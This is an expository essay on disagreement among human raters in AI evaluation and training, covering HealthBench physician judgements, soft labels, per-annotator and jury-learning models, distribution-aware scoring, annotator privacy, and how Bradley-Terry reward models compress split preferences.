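HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests chatbots on health questions by grading their replies against written criteria. To check the grading, doctors judged whether individual replies met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 doctors. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Exactly two doctors judged nearly every case, and doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

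Borgohain and Mariathas then used a statistical model to divide the variation in the answers between three sources:

| Source | Share of variation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 2.4% | Some doctors say "met" more often than others |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Replies meet some criteria more often than others |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else |

Individual doctors account for very little of the disagreement. Seven doctors were unusually strict or lenient, but removing their votes lowered the share of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points.

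The 81.8% residual includes differences between cases as well as disagreement between doctors, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case. They come close to treating it all as disagreement when they describe it as case-specific noise in the doctors' judgement. Suppose two doctors judge whether four replies tell the user to call an ambulance. Three replies do and one doesn't, and both doctors say so. Their answers still vary, because the replies differ. This variation can't come from the doctors, who gave identical answers, or from the criterion, which was the same throughout, so the model counts all of it in the residual.

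We can estimate the real level of agreement from two other figures. Doctors said "met" 77% of the time. Two doctors who answered at random at that rate would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of cases, whereas the actual pairs disagreed in about 22%. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore

1 − 0.22 / 0.354 ≈ 0.38

The published figures imply that about 38% of the variation is common to two doctors judging the same case, though Borgohain and Mariathas do not report this result. The criteria account for at most 16 percentage points of this, so at least 22 points come from differences between replies that both doctors noticed. Those 22 points are part of the 81.8% residual, so disagreement can account for at most about 60 points.

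Borgohain and Mariathas's 2.4% isn't comparable to the ICC of 0.43 they cite from another project, in which clinicians used rating scales. They call the 0.43 substantially higher, but it measures how much clinicians agree, while the 2.4% measures how much clinicians differ in general leniency, so a low value is good. The comparable HealthBench figure is about 0.38.

### Why the doctor matters so much in one study

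The two groups of doctors therefore differed less in overall agreement than the headline figures suggest. The psychiatrists' ICC, pooled across all factors, was 0.27. The groups differed more in how much the scores depended on who was rating. In HealthBench, doctors' general leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variation, while the gaps between the three psychiatrists' averages probably account for more than half of the variation in their ratings on boundaries.

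Qualified doctors disagree partly because of how the question is asked. Suppose a lenient doctor would score five replies 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a strict doctor would score each one point lower. On the five-point scale, they disagree about every reply. If they are instead asked whether each reply is acceptable, and both accept any reply they would score 3 or higher, they disagree only about the fourth, because their difference in strictness changes the answer only near the cutoff.

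The content of the question also matters, because a rater can answer "How empathetic is this reply?" from a general impression. B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, as if B were scoring much the same thing twice. A general impression has less influence on a criterion such as "tells the user to call an ambulance".

The number of doctors also matters. C was one of three psychiatrists on the panel, so C's unusual rule about disclaimers could dominate a factor. A doctor with the same rule would be one of 186 in HealthBench, and might judge most other criteria normally and so not seem strict overall. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for doctors reading particular criteria in their own ways, the criterion's share of the variation fell by half. This suggests that these individual readings account for roughly 8% of the variation, considerably more than general leniency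 does. The 2.4% therefore doesn't show that the doctors shared one outlook.

Five-point scales can also produce good agreement. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, three reviewers used one to grade 900 AI answers to questions based on a German guideline for mouth cancer. The ICC for their averaged scores was 0.96 for accuracy and 0.74 for clarity, compared with 0.43 for the psychiatrists' averaged correctness scores. The cancer reviewers could check each answer against the guideline, but no guideline covers what a chatbot should write to a particular unhappy person.

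A project can supply such a standard itself. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested a rubric for how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Six experienced clinicians used a form with 30 specific items to rate 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Under the rubric, failing to remind the user that the chatbot is an AI is a fault with little potential for harm, so the clinicians didn't have to decide the question that divided A and C. They reached an alpha of 0.77.

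This shows that clinicians can agree about replies to suicidal users, though the conditions favoured agreement. All six worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, and received feedback after each batch of conversations. The conversations also varied widely in quality, with 24% of ratings in the most harmful category and 31% in the best. A high alpha is easier to reach with that much variation than when most replies are fairly good.

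The clinicians still split on 25% of the ratings. When two of them differed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. The rubric partly explains this gap, because the worst fault determines the whole rating. A single item can therefore move the rating from best to worst, for example if one clinician notices that the chatbot never gave a valid crisis number and another overlooks it.

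### Missing information and medical uncertainty

HealthBench also offers evidence about why doctors disagree. A separate group of doctors had labelled some of the users' questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Some questions were uncertain because they left out information or were ambiguously worded, which the user could in principle fix. Others were uncertain because medicine has no clear answer.

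| Kind of question | Cases | Share on which doctors split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds ratio compares the odds that doctors split on an uncertain question with the odds that they split on a clear one, meaning one without uncertainty. For questions with missing context or ambiguous wording, the odds of a split are 28 to 72, or 0.39, compared with 0.15 for clear questions. The ratio for medical uncertainty is close to 1, so doctors split on these questions about as often as on clear ones.

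Borgohain and Mariathas infer that developers could reduce disagreement by adding information that the questions lack. This is reasonable, but nobody has tested it by adding the missing information to the same questions. Questions with missing context may also have different criteria, and doctors split more often on some criteria than on others (30% of cases in the group about seeking context, but only 19% in the group about expressing uncertainty). Uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variation in whether doctors split, so most of the disagreement would remain even with better questions.

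The result for medical uncertainty is easy to overinterpret, because doctors can agree about a reply without agreeing about the medicine. Suppose specialists disagree about whether a treatment works, and the criterion is that the reply should admit this. Two doctors with opposite views of the treatment can both see that the reply does so. If the criterion instead required the reply to recommend the treatment, they might well disagree about whether the reply should meet it.

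*ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical chatbots, had two groups of doctors make the same 82,500 decisions about whether replies met criteria. Where agreement was lowest, the replies were often plausible but left something important unsaid, such as when to go to an emergency department or which medicines to avoid. One doctor may consider the advice implied, while another requires the reply to state it. The criterion could specify whether implied advice is enough.

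Developers can't easily predict which cases will divide doctors. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from the medical specialty, the length and wording of the text, and numerical representations of its meaning. The numerical representations did no better than chance, and the other features did only slightly better. At least two doctors therefore have to judge a case before anyone knows that it is disputed.

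### The effect on a model's score

When doctors disagree, a model can't match all of them, which limits its score. That limit is often higher than the rate at which doctors agree with one another, although many people treat that rate as the ceiling. Borgohain and Mariathas take a similar view of GPT-4.1, the language model that HealthBench used as an automatic grader. They attribute its score of 0.709 against the doctors' judgements mainly to disagreement among the doctors.

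The score is macro F1, the average of one score for "met" answers and one for "not met" answers. Each combines two things: how many of the doctors' answers of that kind the grader reproduces, and how many of the grader's own answers of that kind are right. We can calculate what different graders would achieve if every case had two doctors, who said "met" 77% of the time and split on 22.5% of cases:

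| Grader | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| One doctor compared with the other | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1, as reported | 0.71 |
| Matches every unanimous pair and says "met" when doctors split | 0.80 |
| Matches every unanimous pair and says "not met" when doctors split | 0.86 |

Only GPT-4.1's score is a published result, and the other figures are calculated. They suggest that the splits between doctors don't fully explain a score of 0.71, because a grader could score considerably higher without resolving any of them. The practical ceiling is below 0.86, since two doctors sometimes agree on an answer that most of their colleagues would reject. But GPT-4.1 must also have contradicted many unanimous pairs, and those cases deserve a separate check before anyone attributes the rest of the shortfall to disagreement between doctors.

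A model can agree with a panel more closely than the panel's members agree with one another. In the suicide-risk study, four AI judges had alphas of 0.77 to 0.82 with the clinicians' majority answer, while the individual clinicians had an alpha of 0.77 with one another. A panel's combined answer is easier to match than a single person's, so these scores don't make the AI judges better than the clinicians, and Chi and colleagues give the same warning about their own AI judges.

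The choice of standard can greatly change a score. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI systems that grade medical text, describes one whose grades matched at least one expert's 83% of the time but the majority's only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is easy when experts disagree, because if they split on a yes-or-no question, either answer counts as correct. Developers should therefore report a model's results on unanimous and disputed cases separately, along with the rule for choosing the correct answer.

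### Better questions, a recorded spread or a policy

Some of these splits call for a better question. The psychiatrists' scale for boundaries, for example, describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care. A reply that sends the user to a doctor, makes no diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits half of each description, so the psychiatrists had to decide for themselves which half mattered. Asking three yes-or-no questions instead, on disclaimers, diagnosis and referral, would show whether they saw different things in the reply or only weighed them differently. Reply B, which gives the woman a crisis number and suggests seeing a doctor this week, would get "no", "no" and "yes", and A and C could probably agree on all three.

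The psychiatrists would still disagree about whether a chatbot should always say that it is an AI, and that calls for a policy. Jafari and colleagues note that strict reminders may put off people who have no other support, while a relaxed approach may leave users unsure what they are talking to. Psychiatrists can provide evidence about how often each happens, but the company, a regulator or a representative panel has to decide which risk to accept. Averaging the psychiatrists' scores doesn't settle this. If A gives a reply a 4 and C gives it a 2, the average is 3, which the scale defines as a partial disclaimer in a reply that is still slightly too directive, a judgment neither psychiatrist made. If the rule is stated, a crisis service and a general chatbot can also have different rules, and outsiders can object to them.

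A developer should record the spread of answers when doctors have the same information and understand the question in the same way, but still disagree and the evidence can't settle it. For the woman who lost her job, one psychiatrist may expect Reply B to get her to a doctor, while another expects it to make her close the chat, and neither has met her. The panel should be much larger than three, and the record should include each doctor's reasons. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their outlook before they start and recording it with their scores. Given what Lin and colleagues found about stated criteria, a developer should also check whether experts who state the same outlook score alike.

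A company that records the spread of answers must still decide what its chatbot should write. If 70 of 100 psychiatrists would leave out the crisis number and 30 consider it essential, the company could follow the majority, but a more cautious one might include the number whenever at least a fifth of psychiatrists consider it essential, on the grounds that an unnecessary phone number does less harm than a missing one. It could apply that rule only if it had kept the 30 answers.

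## Training and scoring a model on the full spread of answers

If 60% of readers say a joke about old people is harmless and 40% disagree, the developer of a newspaper's moderation system can train a model on that split or on the single label "harmless". Methods for keeping the split differ in how much they preserve about who gave which answer.

### What a single label removes

Suppose five annotators judge ten such jokes, and every joke gets three votes for "harmless" and two for "offensive". Majority voting labels all ten harmless, as if nobody had objected. The same two annotators may have been outvoted every time, or the objections may have rotated so that each of the five was outvoted on four jokes.

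How much of this a developer can find out depends on what the dataset's publisher releases. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, distinguish four levels of detail:

| What the publisher releases | What a developer can learn about the ten jokes |
|---|---|
| One label per item | All ten are "harmless" |
| The share of votes for each label | Each joke split the annotators 3 to 2 |
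| Each annotator's answers, under an anonymous number | Whether the same two people objected every time |
| Those answers, plus facts about each annotator | Whether the objectors were, for example, both over seventy |

To see how well majority labels represent individuals, Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator and the majority in three datasets that had kept everyone's answers. Kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators who judged whether a text expressed disgust. About a third of the 1,481 annotators who judged whether a text was positive or negative had very low agreement with the majority. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have been careless. Disgust is also rare in the texts, so a few different answers can lower kappa a lot.

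On the positive-or-negative task, White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority, compared with 0.37 for Black annotators. Differences by gender and politics were not statistically significant. The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26), so race poorly predicts which annotators get outvoted. The reported p-value of 0.03 may also overstate the evidence for the gap, because the published test statistics imply about 2,390 observations from at most 1,481 annotators.

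Most datasets have too few answers per item to show such patterns clearly. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more, for conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part, 173 raters in India and the United States judged 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings. In the other, 123 American raters each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers recruited these raters to cover three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups, and later removed 19 of them for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

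The American raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" counted as "unsafe". In-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

The experts write the company's rating guidelines, so their labels represent its policy, while the raters' answers are closer to evidence about public opinion. A gap between the two doesn't show that either group was wrong. A developer who has only the majority label can't tell whether 40% of the raters shared the experts' concern about a conversation or nobody did. Even DICES can't show what people over seventy think, because its oldest age group is "Gen X and older", with 27 of the 104 remaining raters.

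### Soft labels

Soft labels preserve the share of votes for each answer, but not who cast them. Developers usually train a classifier by minimising a quantity called cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ t_k ln q_k

Here t_k is the target for label k, q_k is the probability the model gives that label, and Σ means summing over all labels. For a joke with three votes for "harmless" and two for "offensive", the majority target is 1 for "harmless" and 0 for "offensive", and the soft target is 0.6 and 0.4.

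| Predicted probability of "harmless" | Loss with the majority target | Loss with the soft target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

The loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain that the joke is harmless if the target is the majority label. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model gives "harmless" a probability of exactly 60%, and it is very high when the model is nearly certain. Training on the soft label gives the same average loss as showing the model the joke five times, three times labeled "harmless" and twice labeled "offensive".

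An influential early test used CIFAR-10H, an image recognition dataset that Joshua Peterson and colleagues published in 2019. It has about 50 people's answers for each of 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. Models trained on the spread of answers coped better with unfamiliar kinds of image than models trained on single labels. Each photograph had a right answer, but when some people mistook a blurry cat for a dog, their answers carried information about how the two look alike. Soft labels can therefore help even when the disagreement comes from mistakes.

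Soft labels have also helped with political arguments. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had at least three annotators judge whether each of 1,482 tweets contained an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. In their preliminary experiments, soft labels gave better results than majority labels, especially on the tweets that annotators disagreed about most.

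A larger comparison found much less benefit. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist, and they disagreed on 34.1% of them. Carelessness explains little of this disagreement. When the researchers repeated 96 comments, annotators changed their answers only 6.6% of the time, whereas two annotators judging the same comment disagreed about 23% of the time.

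Bazaid and Zubiaga then trained two Arabic language models on majority labels and on soft labels. The models predicted the majority label equally well after either kind of training, with an average macro-F1 of 0.751. Their predictions of the share of annotators who would call a comment sexist were off by an average of 25.4 percentage points after training on majority labels and 24.3 points after training on soft labels. Most of the individual comparisons behind this small gain were not statistically significant.

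The average also combines two opposite effects. In seven of eight comparisons, soft labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators' answers on comments the annotators had disagreed about. In six of the eight, soft labels moved the predictions further from those answers on comments where the annotators had been unanimous. We would expect this if a model trained on soft labels couldn't identify which comments people disagree about, and so made less confident predictions on all of them.

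Majority labels also convey some of the disagreement indirectly, which may be why soft labels added so little. If annotators split 2 to 1 on a certain kind of comment, sometimes one way and sometimes the other, similar comments will get different majority labels, and a model trained on them will learn an intermediate probability. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that the more annotators had called a comment sexist, the more often their models trained on majority labels did too.

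A developer can also ask a large language model for a soft label directly. When Bazaid and Zubiaga asked GPT-5.6 Terra how many of three annotators would call a comment sexist, its average error on the combined test set was 19.9 points, compared with 23.4 when they asked for a yes or no. The same question worked badly with some smaller models. One of them, Fanar, gave a number higher than three for 958 of 1,347 comments.

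### Different votes behind the same soft label

Even a perfect soft label doesn't show how the votes came about. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, studied three research assistants who labelled the emotions in 1,677 short passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The assistants could choose up to three emotions for a passage. Three different sets of answers can give "fear" two-thirds of the votes and "anticipation" one-third:

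| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person sees both emotions | Fear and anticipation | Fear | No emotion |
| People read the passage differently | Fear | Fear | Anticipation |
| One person didn't answer | Fear and anticipation | Fear | Blank |

The last row gives these shares only if the developer counts the blank as a "no" to both emotions. If the developer leaves out the blank, the shares are 1 for fear and one-half for anticipation.

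These differences affected the real data. When annotator 1 chose fear for a passage, annotator 3 chose anticipation about one and a half times as often as usual. Yet each of them combined the two emotions in one answer less often than chance would predict, which suggests they treated them as competing readings. Annotator 2 labelled only 184 passages and left most of the book blank. On a scale from 0 to 1, her agreement with annotator 1 was 0.08 over the whole book but 0.39 on the passages she labelled. Some of that rise may come from her choice of passages, because the other two also agreed more on those.

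Öhman and colleagues therefore recommend storing each annotator's original answers and recording a blank separately from "no emotion". A developer can calculate a soft label from these records, but the calculation can't be reversed.

### Predicting each annotator's answer

A model can instead predict how each annotator would answer. Prabhakaran and colleagues developed a well-known version of this method, which they published in 2022 with Davani as lead author. A shared part of the model reads the comment, and a small separate output for each annotator predicts that person's label. The training loss, in the general form that Xu and Jurgens give, is

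L = Σ (over comments i) Σ (over annotators j who judged i) −ln p_j(y_ij)

where y_ij is annotator j's answer to comment i, and p_j(y_ij) is the probability that annotator j's output gives to that answer. Everyone's answers train the shared part, but each output learns only from its own annotator. If the same two people object to every joke about old people, their outputs learn to predict "offensive" and the other three learn to predict "harmless". Counting the predictions then gives the 60% to 40% split. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that this design helps to show how uncertain a prediction is, without a significant loss of accuracy.

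Bazaid and Zubiaga also tried this design. Its predicted shares were off by 23.5 points on average, slightly less than with soft labels, and it predicted the majority about as well as the other methods. But the differences between its outputs for individual annotators did not reliably predict which comments people would disagree on.

Sparse data is a bigger obstacle in most projects. Each of Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators judged more than 2,000 comments, but the 1,481 people in the sentiment dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues examined gave an average of only 40 answers each. A separate output for each person can't learn much from 40 answers.

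One remedy is to give each annotator an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns and uses with the text. The model then needs only one output for all annotators. Annotators who answer alike tend to get similar embeddings, so one person's answers help predict another's. Xu and Jurgens say this works for thousands of annotators with few answers each.

Large language models offer another option, which teams tried in a 2025 competition called Learning With Disagreements. Entrants could predict label distributions, individual annotators' answers or both. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed a language model examples of an annotator's past answers and asked it to predict the next one. They then combined the predictions for different annotators into soft labels, which came second overall. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola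 and colleagues, 2025), the three teams that predicted distributions best all built them from predictions of individual annotators' answers.

### Choosing whose predicted votes count

Once a model can predict individual annotators' votes, a developer has to decide how to combine them. If every annotator counts equally, the result depends on the mix of people who happened to work on the project. In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the developer chooses a panel of jurors instead. According to Xu and Jurgens, the model predicts each juror's vote from the text and the annotator's identity and demographic details.

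Suppose the model predicts that 20% of younger annotators and 75% of those over seventy would label as offensive the comment "Nobody over seventy should be allowed to vote". A jury of twelve with two members over seventy would then cast an average of 3.5 votes for "offensive" (10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.75). With six older members the average would be 5.7, short of a majority, and with nine it would be 7.4. The developer could use a jury that matches the newspaper's readership, or give more seats to the people a comment targets. Either way, the choice is on record and outsiders can challenge it.

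However, the jurors never vote. The model can only predict their votes from patterns in their past answers, whereas a real panel could notice that the comment was a sarcastic reply to another reader, discuss it and change its mind. A predicted jury therefore doesn't have the authority that Coyne gives to a representative panel.

Demographic details may also improve the predictions less than expected. Leonardelli and colleagues report that the winning team gained a lot from examples of each annotator's past answers and almost nothing from details such as age and gender. Another team, using a smaller model, did benefit from knowing annotators' nationality and ethnicity. A developer may still need demographic details to decide who sits on the jury.

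### Grouping annotators who agree

A developer with little data per annotator and no demographic details can group people by how they answer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) calculated kappa for each pair of annotators on the items both had judged, grouped those with high agreement, and trained models to predict each group's majority vote. One of the datasets, in Nigerian Pidgin, had eleven annotators, one of whom had labelled 46% of the texts and another only 4%. The method split them into groups of three, three and five.

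Across 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, models that predicted the answers of each annotator group usually scored higher than models trained on majority labels. In many of these datasets, though, every annotator judged every item, so each group was a single person.

The size of the advantage is also doubtful, because some of the majority-label models seem to have learned almost nothing. On Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, the majority-label model had a macro-F1 of 23.5 out of 100. A program that always answered "negative" would score about 23.7, given the published share of each label. On Mozambican Portuguese, the majority-label model scored 26.5, the same as a program that always answered "neutral" would. The best group-based models scored 71.8 and 66.3 on these two datasets, but almost any working model would have done much better than the majority-label models.

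Belay and colleagues also scored every model against the majority label, after a final vote with one vote per group, regardless of size. The results therefore don't show whether the models preserved minority views. If 60 annotators found a joke harmless and 40 found it offensive, a model scored this way would get credit only for answering "harmless".

### Scoring the predictions

A model trained on the full spread of answers needs a score that takes the spread into account. Suppose annotators A, B and C find a joke harmless, and D and E find it offensive. Three models make these predictions:

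| | Predicted share for "harmless" | Predictions for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | "Harmless" for everyone |
| Model 2 | 45% | "Offensive" for everyone |
| Model 3 | 60% | "Harmless" for A, B and D, "offensive" for C and E |

Accuracy against the majority depends only on whether the model's most likely label is "harmless". Manhattan distance is the sum of the gaps between each label's predicted and actual shares. For model 1 it is |0.9 − 0.6| + |0.1 − 0.4| = 0.6, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 2 (the worst possible result). Per-annotator error is the proportion of individual answers that the model gets wrong.

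| | Matches the majority? | Manhattan distance | Per-annotator error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | 0.6 | 40% |
| Model 2 | No | 0.3 | 60% |
| Model 3 | Yes | 0 | 40% |

Model 2 fails on accuracy even though it estimates the split more closely than model 1 does. Model 3 gets the split exactly right but attributes one objection to the wrong person, so it makes as many individual errors as model 1.

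Manhattan distance works poorly for ratings because it ignores how far apart the ratings are on the scale. The voting comment received ratings of 1, 1, 1, 4 and 5. A model that predicts a rating of 2 for everyone gets a distance of 2, the worst possible, because nobody gave that rating. A model that predicts 5 for everyone gets 1.6. Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. That is 1.6 points for the model that predicts 2 and 2.6 points for the model that predicts 5, so the model that predicts 2 now scores better.

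The choice of score can determine who wins a competition. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite a 2023 contest on detecting sexist tweets in which one team came first when the organisers scored single labels but 14th to 16th when they scored distributions.

The largest dataset in the Learning With Disagreements competition had 18,778 social media exchanges in nine languages. An average of about five annotators judged whether the reply in each exchange was ironic.

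| | Manhattan distance | Per-annotator error |
|---|---|---|
| Best system | 0.422 | 28.9% |
| Always the most common answer or distribution | 0.518 | 31.6% |
| Random predictions | 0.687 | 49.9% |

A distance of 0.422 means that the best system's estimate of the share who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points on average. This is better than it sounds, because five answers are a small sample. If 60% of people would see irony in a reply, a model that predicted exactly 60% would still have an average distance of 0.33 from the answers of five randomly chosen people.

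Predicting individual annotators' answers was harder. Only the winning team clearly beat the simple strategy of always giving the most common answer, and by less than 3 percentage points. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that this was because the dataset had so many annotators (506). On the VariErr data, which has only four annotators, the best system had an error of 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the simple strategy. The leading systems on VariErr also used the annotators' written reasons for their answers, which most datasets don't include.

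All the annotators in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition doesn't show how well these systems would predict the answers of new people. A newspaper that wanted to know what its readers think would need such predictions, because most of its readers have never labelled data.

Scoring a model against each annotator separately can also show whose standards the model is closest to, which a score against the majority label would hide. On Bazaid and Zubiaga's Moroccan comments, GPT-5.6 Terra agreed 83% to 85% of the time with the two annotators who called more than half of the comments sexist, but only 73% of the time with the third, who called 35% sexist. The models that the researchers trained themselves agreed about equally with all three.

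### Privacy

Predicting how each annotator will answer requires a lasting record of that person's answers. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend publishing such records, preferably under anonymous numbers, with demographic details when this can be done responsibly. The DICES raters signed a consent form and could decline to answer any question about themselves.

Replacing names with numbers gives raters limited privacy. The DICES records combine each rater's age group, gender and ethnicity with her verdicts on 350 conversations, many of them about race or politics. Only 13 of the 104 remaining raters are multiracial. Someone who knew that a multiracial colleague had taken part might need only her gender and approximate age to narrow the records to a few people, and could then read what those people consider biased or harmful.

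Broad demographic categories make it harder to identify individual annotators, but they also make the data less useful. Putting everyone from Gen X upwards in one age group protects an eighty-year-old woman from being recognised, but nobody can check whether people her age object to jokes that younger raters accept. A company could keep the individual records private and publish only the label distributions, but outsiders couldn't check whether the same people were always outvoted.

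A model trained to imitate a particular annotator can keep predicting her answers after she has left the project, including on subjects she never agreed to judge. Her consent to having her answers collected doesn't necessarily cover this, so a developer should ask for her consent to it separately.

### From a distribution to a decision

The newspaper must eventually either keep a comment on its site or remove it. A developer who keeps the full distribution of answers can make that decision by applying a stated rule after the model has made its prediction, and can change the rule later without collecting new labels.

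The rule can depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the newspaper wants to minimise the total harm to its readers, it should remove a comment when the share of readers who find it offensive is above

threshold = r / (r + k)

where r is the harm that removing the comment does to a reader who doesn't find it offensive, and k is the harm that keeping it does to a reader who does. If the two are equal, the threshold is one-half, and a joke that offends 40% of readers stays. If keeping an offensive joke does twice as much harm, the threshold is one-third, and the same joke comes down. The editors still have to choose the values of r and k, but readers can see the rule and argue with it.

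A model trained on majority labels also produces probabilities, but the newspaper can't use them in this rule because they estimate how likely it is that most annotators would object, rather than what share would object. If each joke of a certain kind offends 40% of people, a panel of 100 will almost never produce a majority against one. A model trained on that panel's majority labels will learn a probability close to zero for such jokes, so lowering the threshold to one-third won't remove the jokes.

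The newspaper could also send comments that people disagree about to a human moderator, but current models are not good at finding them. On Bazaid and Zubiaga's combined test set, the best system at this task marked 49% of comments as contested, but annotators had disagreed on only 31%. We can calculate from its published score that only about 40% of the comments it marked were contested, and that it missed more than a third of the contested comments.

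A newspaper that will always follow the majority has little reason to train on anything but majority labels. They are simpler, and in Bazaid and Zubiaga's results, models trained on them predicted the majority just as well. The newspaper should still keep the individual answers, stored securely and with the annotators' consent. If older readers later complain that the system ignores them, the newspaper will need those answers to check the complaint.

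## Disagreement in comparisons of chatbot replies

When annotators compare chatbot replies, the reward model reduces their choices to a single score for each reply. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer the warm Reply A for the woman who lost her job, and 40 prefer the brisk Reply B. The two scores can reflect that disagreement only through the difference between them.

### From votes to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The chance that an annotator prefers A to B is

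P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies. This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 points to both scores changes nothing, because only the gap matters.

Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as soft labels. If the developer keeps all 100 votes, the best prediction is 60%, which requires a gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer keeps only the majority label, "A is better", the target is 100%, which no finite gap reaches, so training keeps widening the gap. In practice developers stop training at some point or penalise extreme scores, but the size of the gap then depends on those settings rather than on the votes. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues,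 2026), many prominent projects take the majority vote first and treat the rest as noise.

Even a gap of 0.41 doesn't mean that the finished chatbot will write replies like A 60% of the time. The usual training method rewards high scores and penalises the chatbot for drifting from its original behaviour. If it works perfectly, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × score)

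where β sets how hard the training pushes. Suppose the original chatbot was equally likely to write A and B. With β = 1, it now writes A in 60% of the cases where it writes one of the two. With β = 10, the odds become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, and it writes A 98% of the time. A reward model can therefore record a split accurately while the chatbot trained on it hardly ever gives the reply that 40% of people wanted.

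### The same split from indifference and from conflict

A 60% to 40% split in favour of reply A can come from undecided annotators who all lean slightly towards A, or from two groups with firm, opposite views. The formula gives a gap of 0.41 in both cases, although either reply would suit everyone in the first case and A would not suit 40% of the annotators in the second. Asking the same annotators again would distinguish the two cases.

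Collecting more pairs doesn't necessarily show whether annotators disagree or are choosing at random. Suppose half the annotators rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50% to 50%, as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings would reveal the difference, because neither group puts B first, whereas about a third of random rankings would. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between pairs cannot in general identify different types of annotator, and that developers need rankings of at least three replies to do so.

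Votes also don't show how much each person cares. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poorer families pay for college. Most users are well off and prefer other information, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grant.

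Say 80% of the users are well off and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it brings an average gain of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but 80% of users vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the users' income "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model. They prove that no method can always rank replies by their average benefit from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The ranking is correct under some conditions, for example when people's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every reply. That assumption is reasonable for careless clicking, but not for disagreements that arise because some students need the money.

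### A compromise can beat the majority's favourite

With three replies, the scores can even contradict the majority. Suppose Reply C is a curter version of Reply B, with the crisis number and little else. 55% of annotators care most about warmth and rank the replies A, B, C, while the other 45% care most about the crisis number and rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other replies, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair scores B highest, at 0.53, with A at 0 and C at −0.99.

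| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first reply | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

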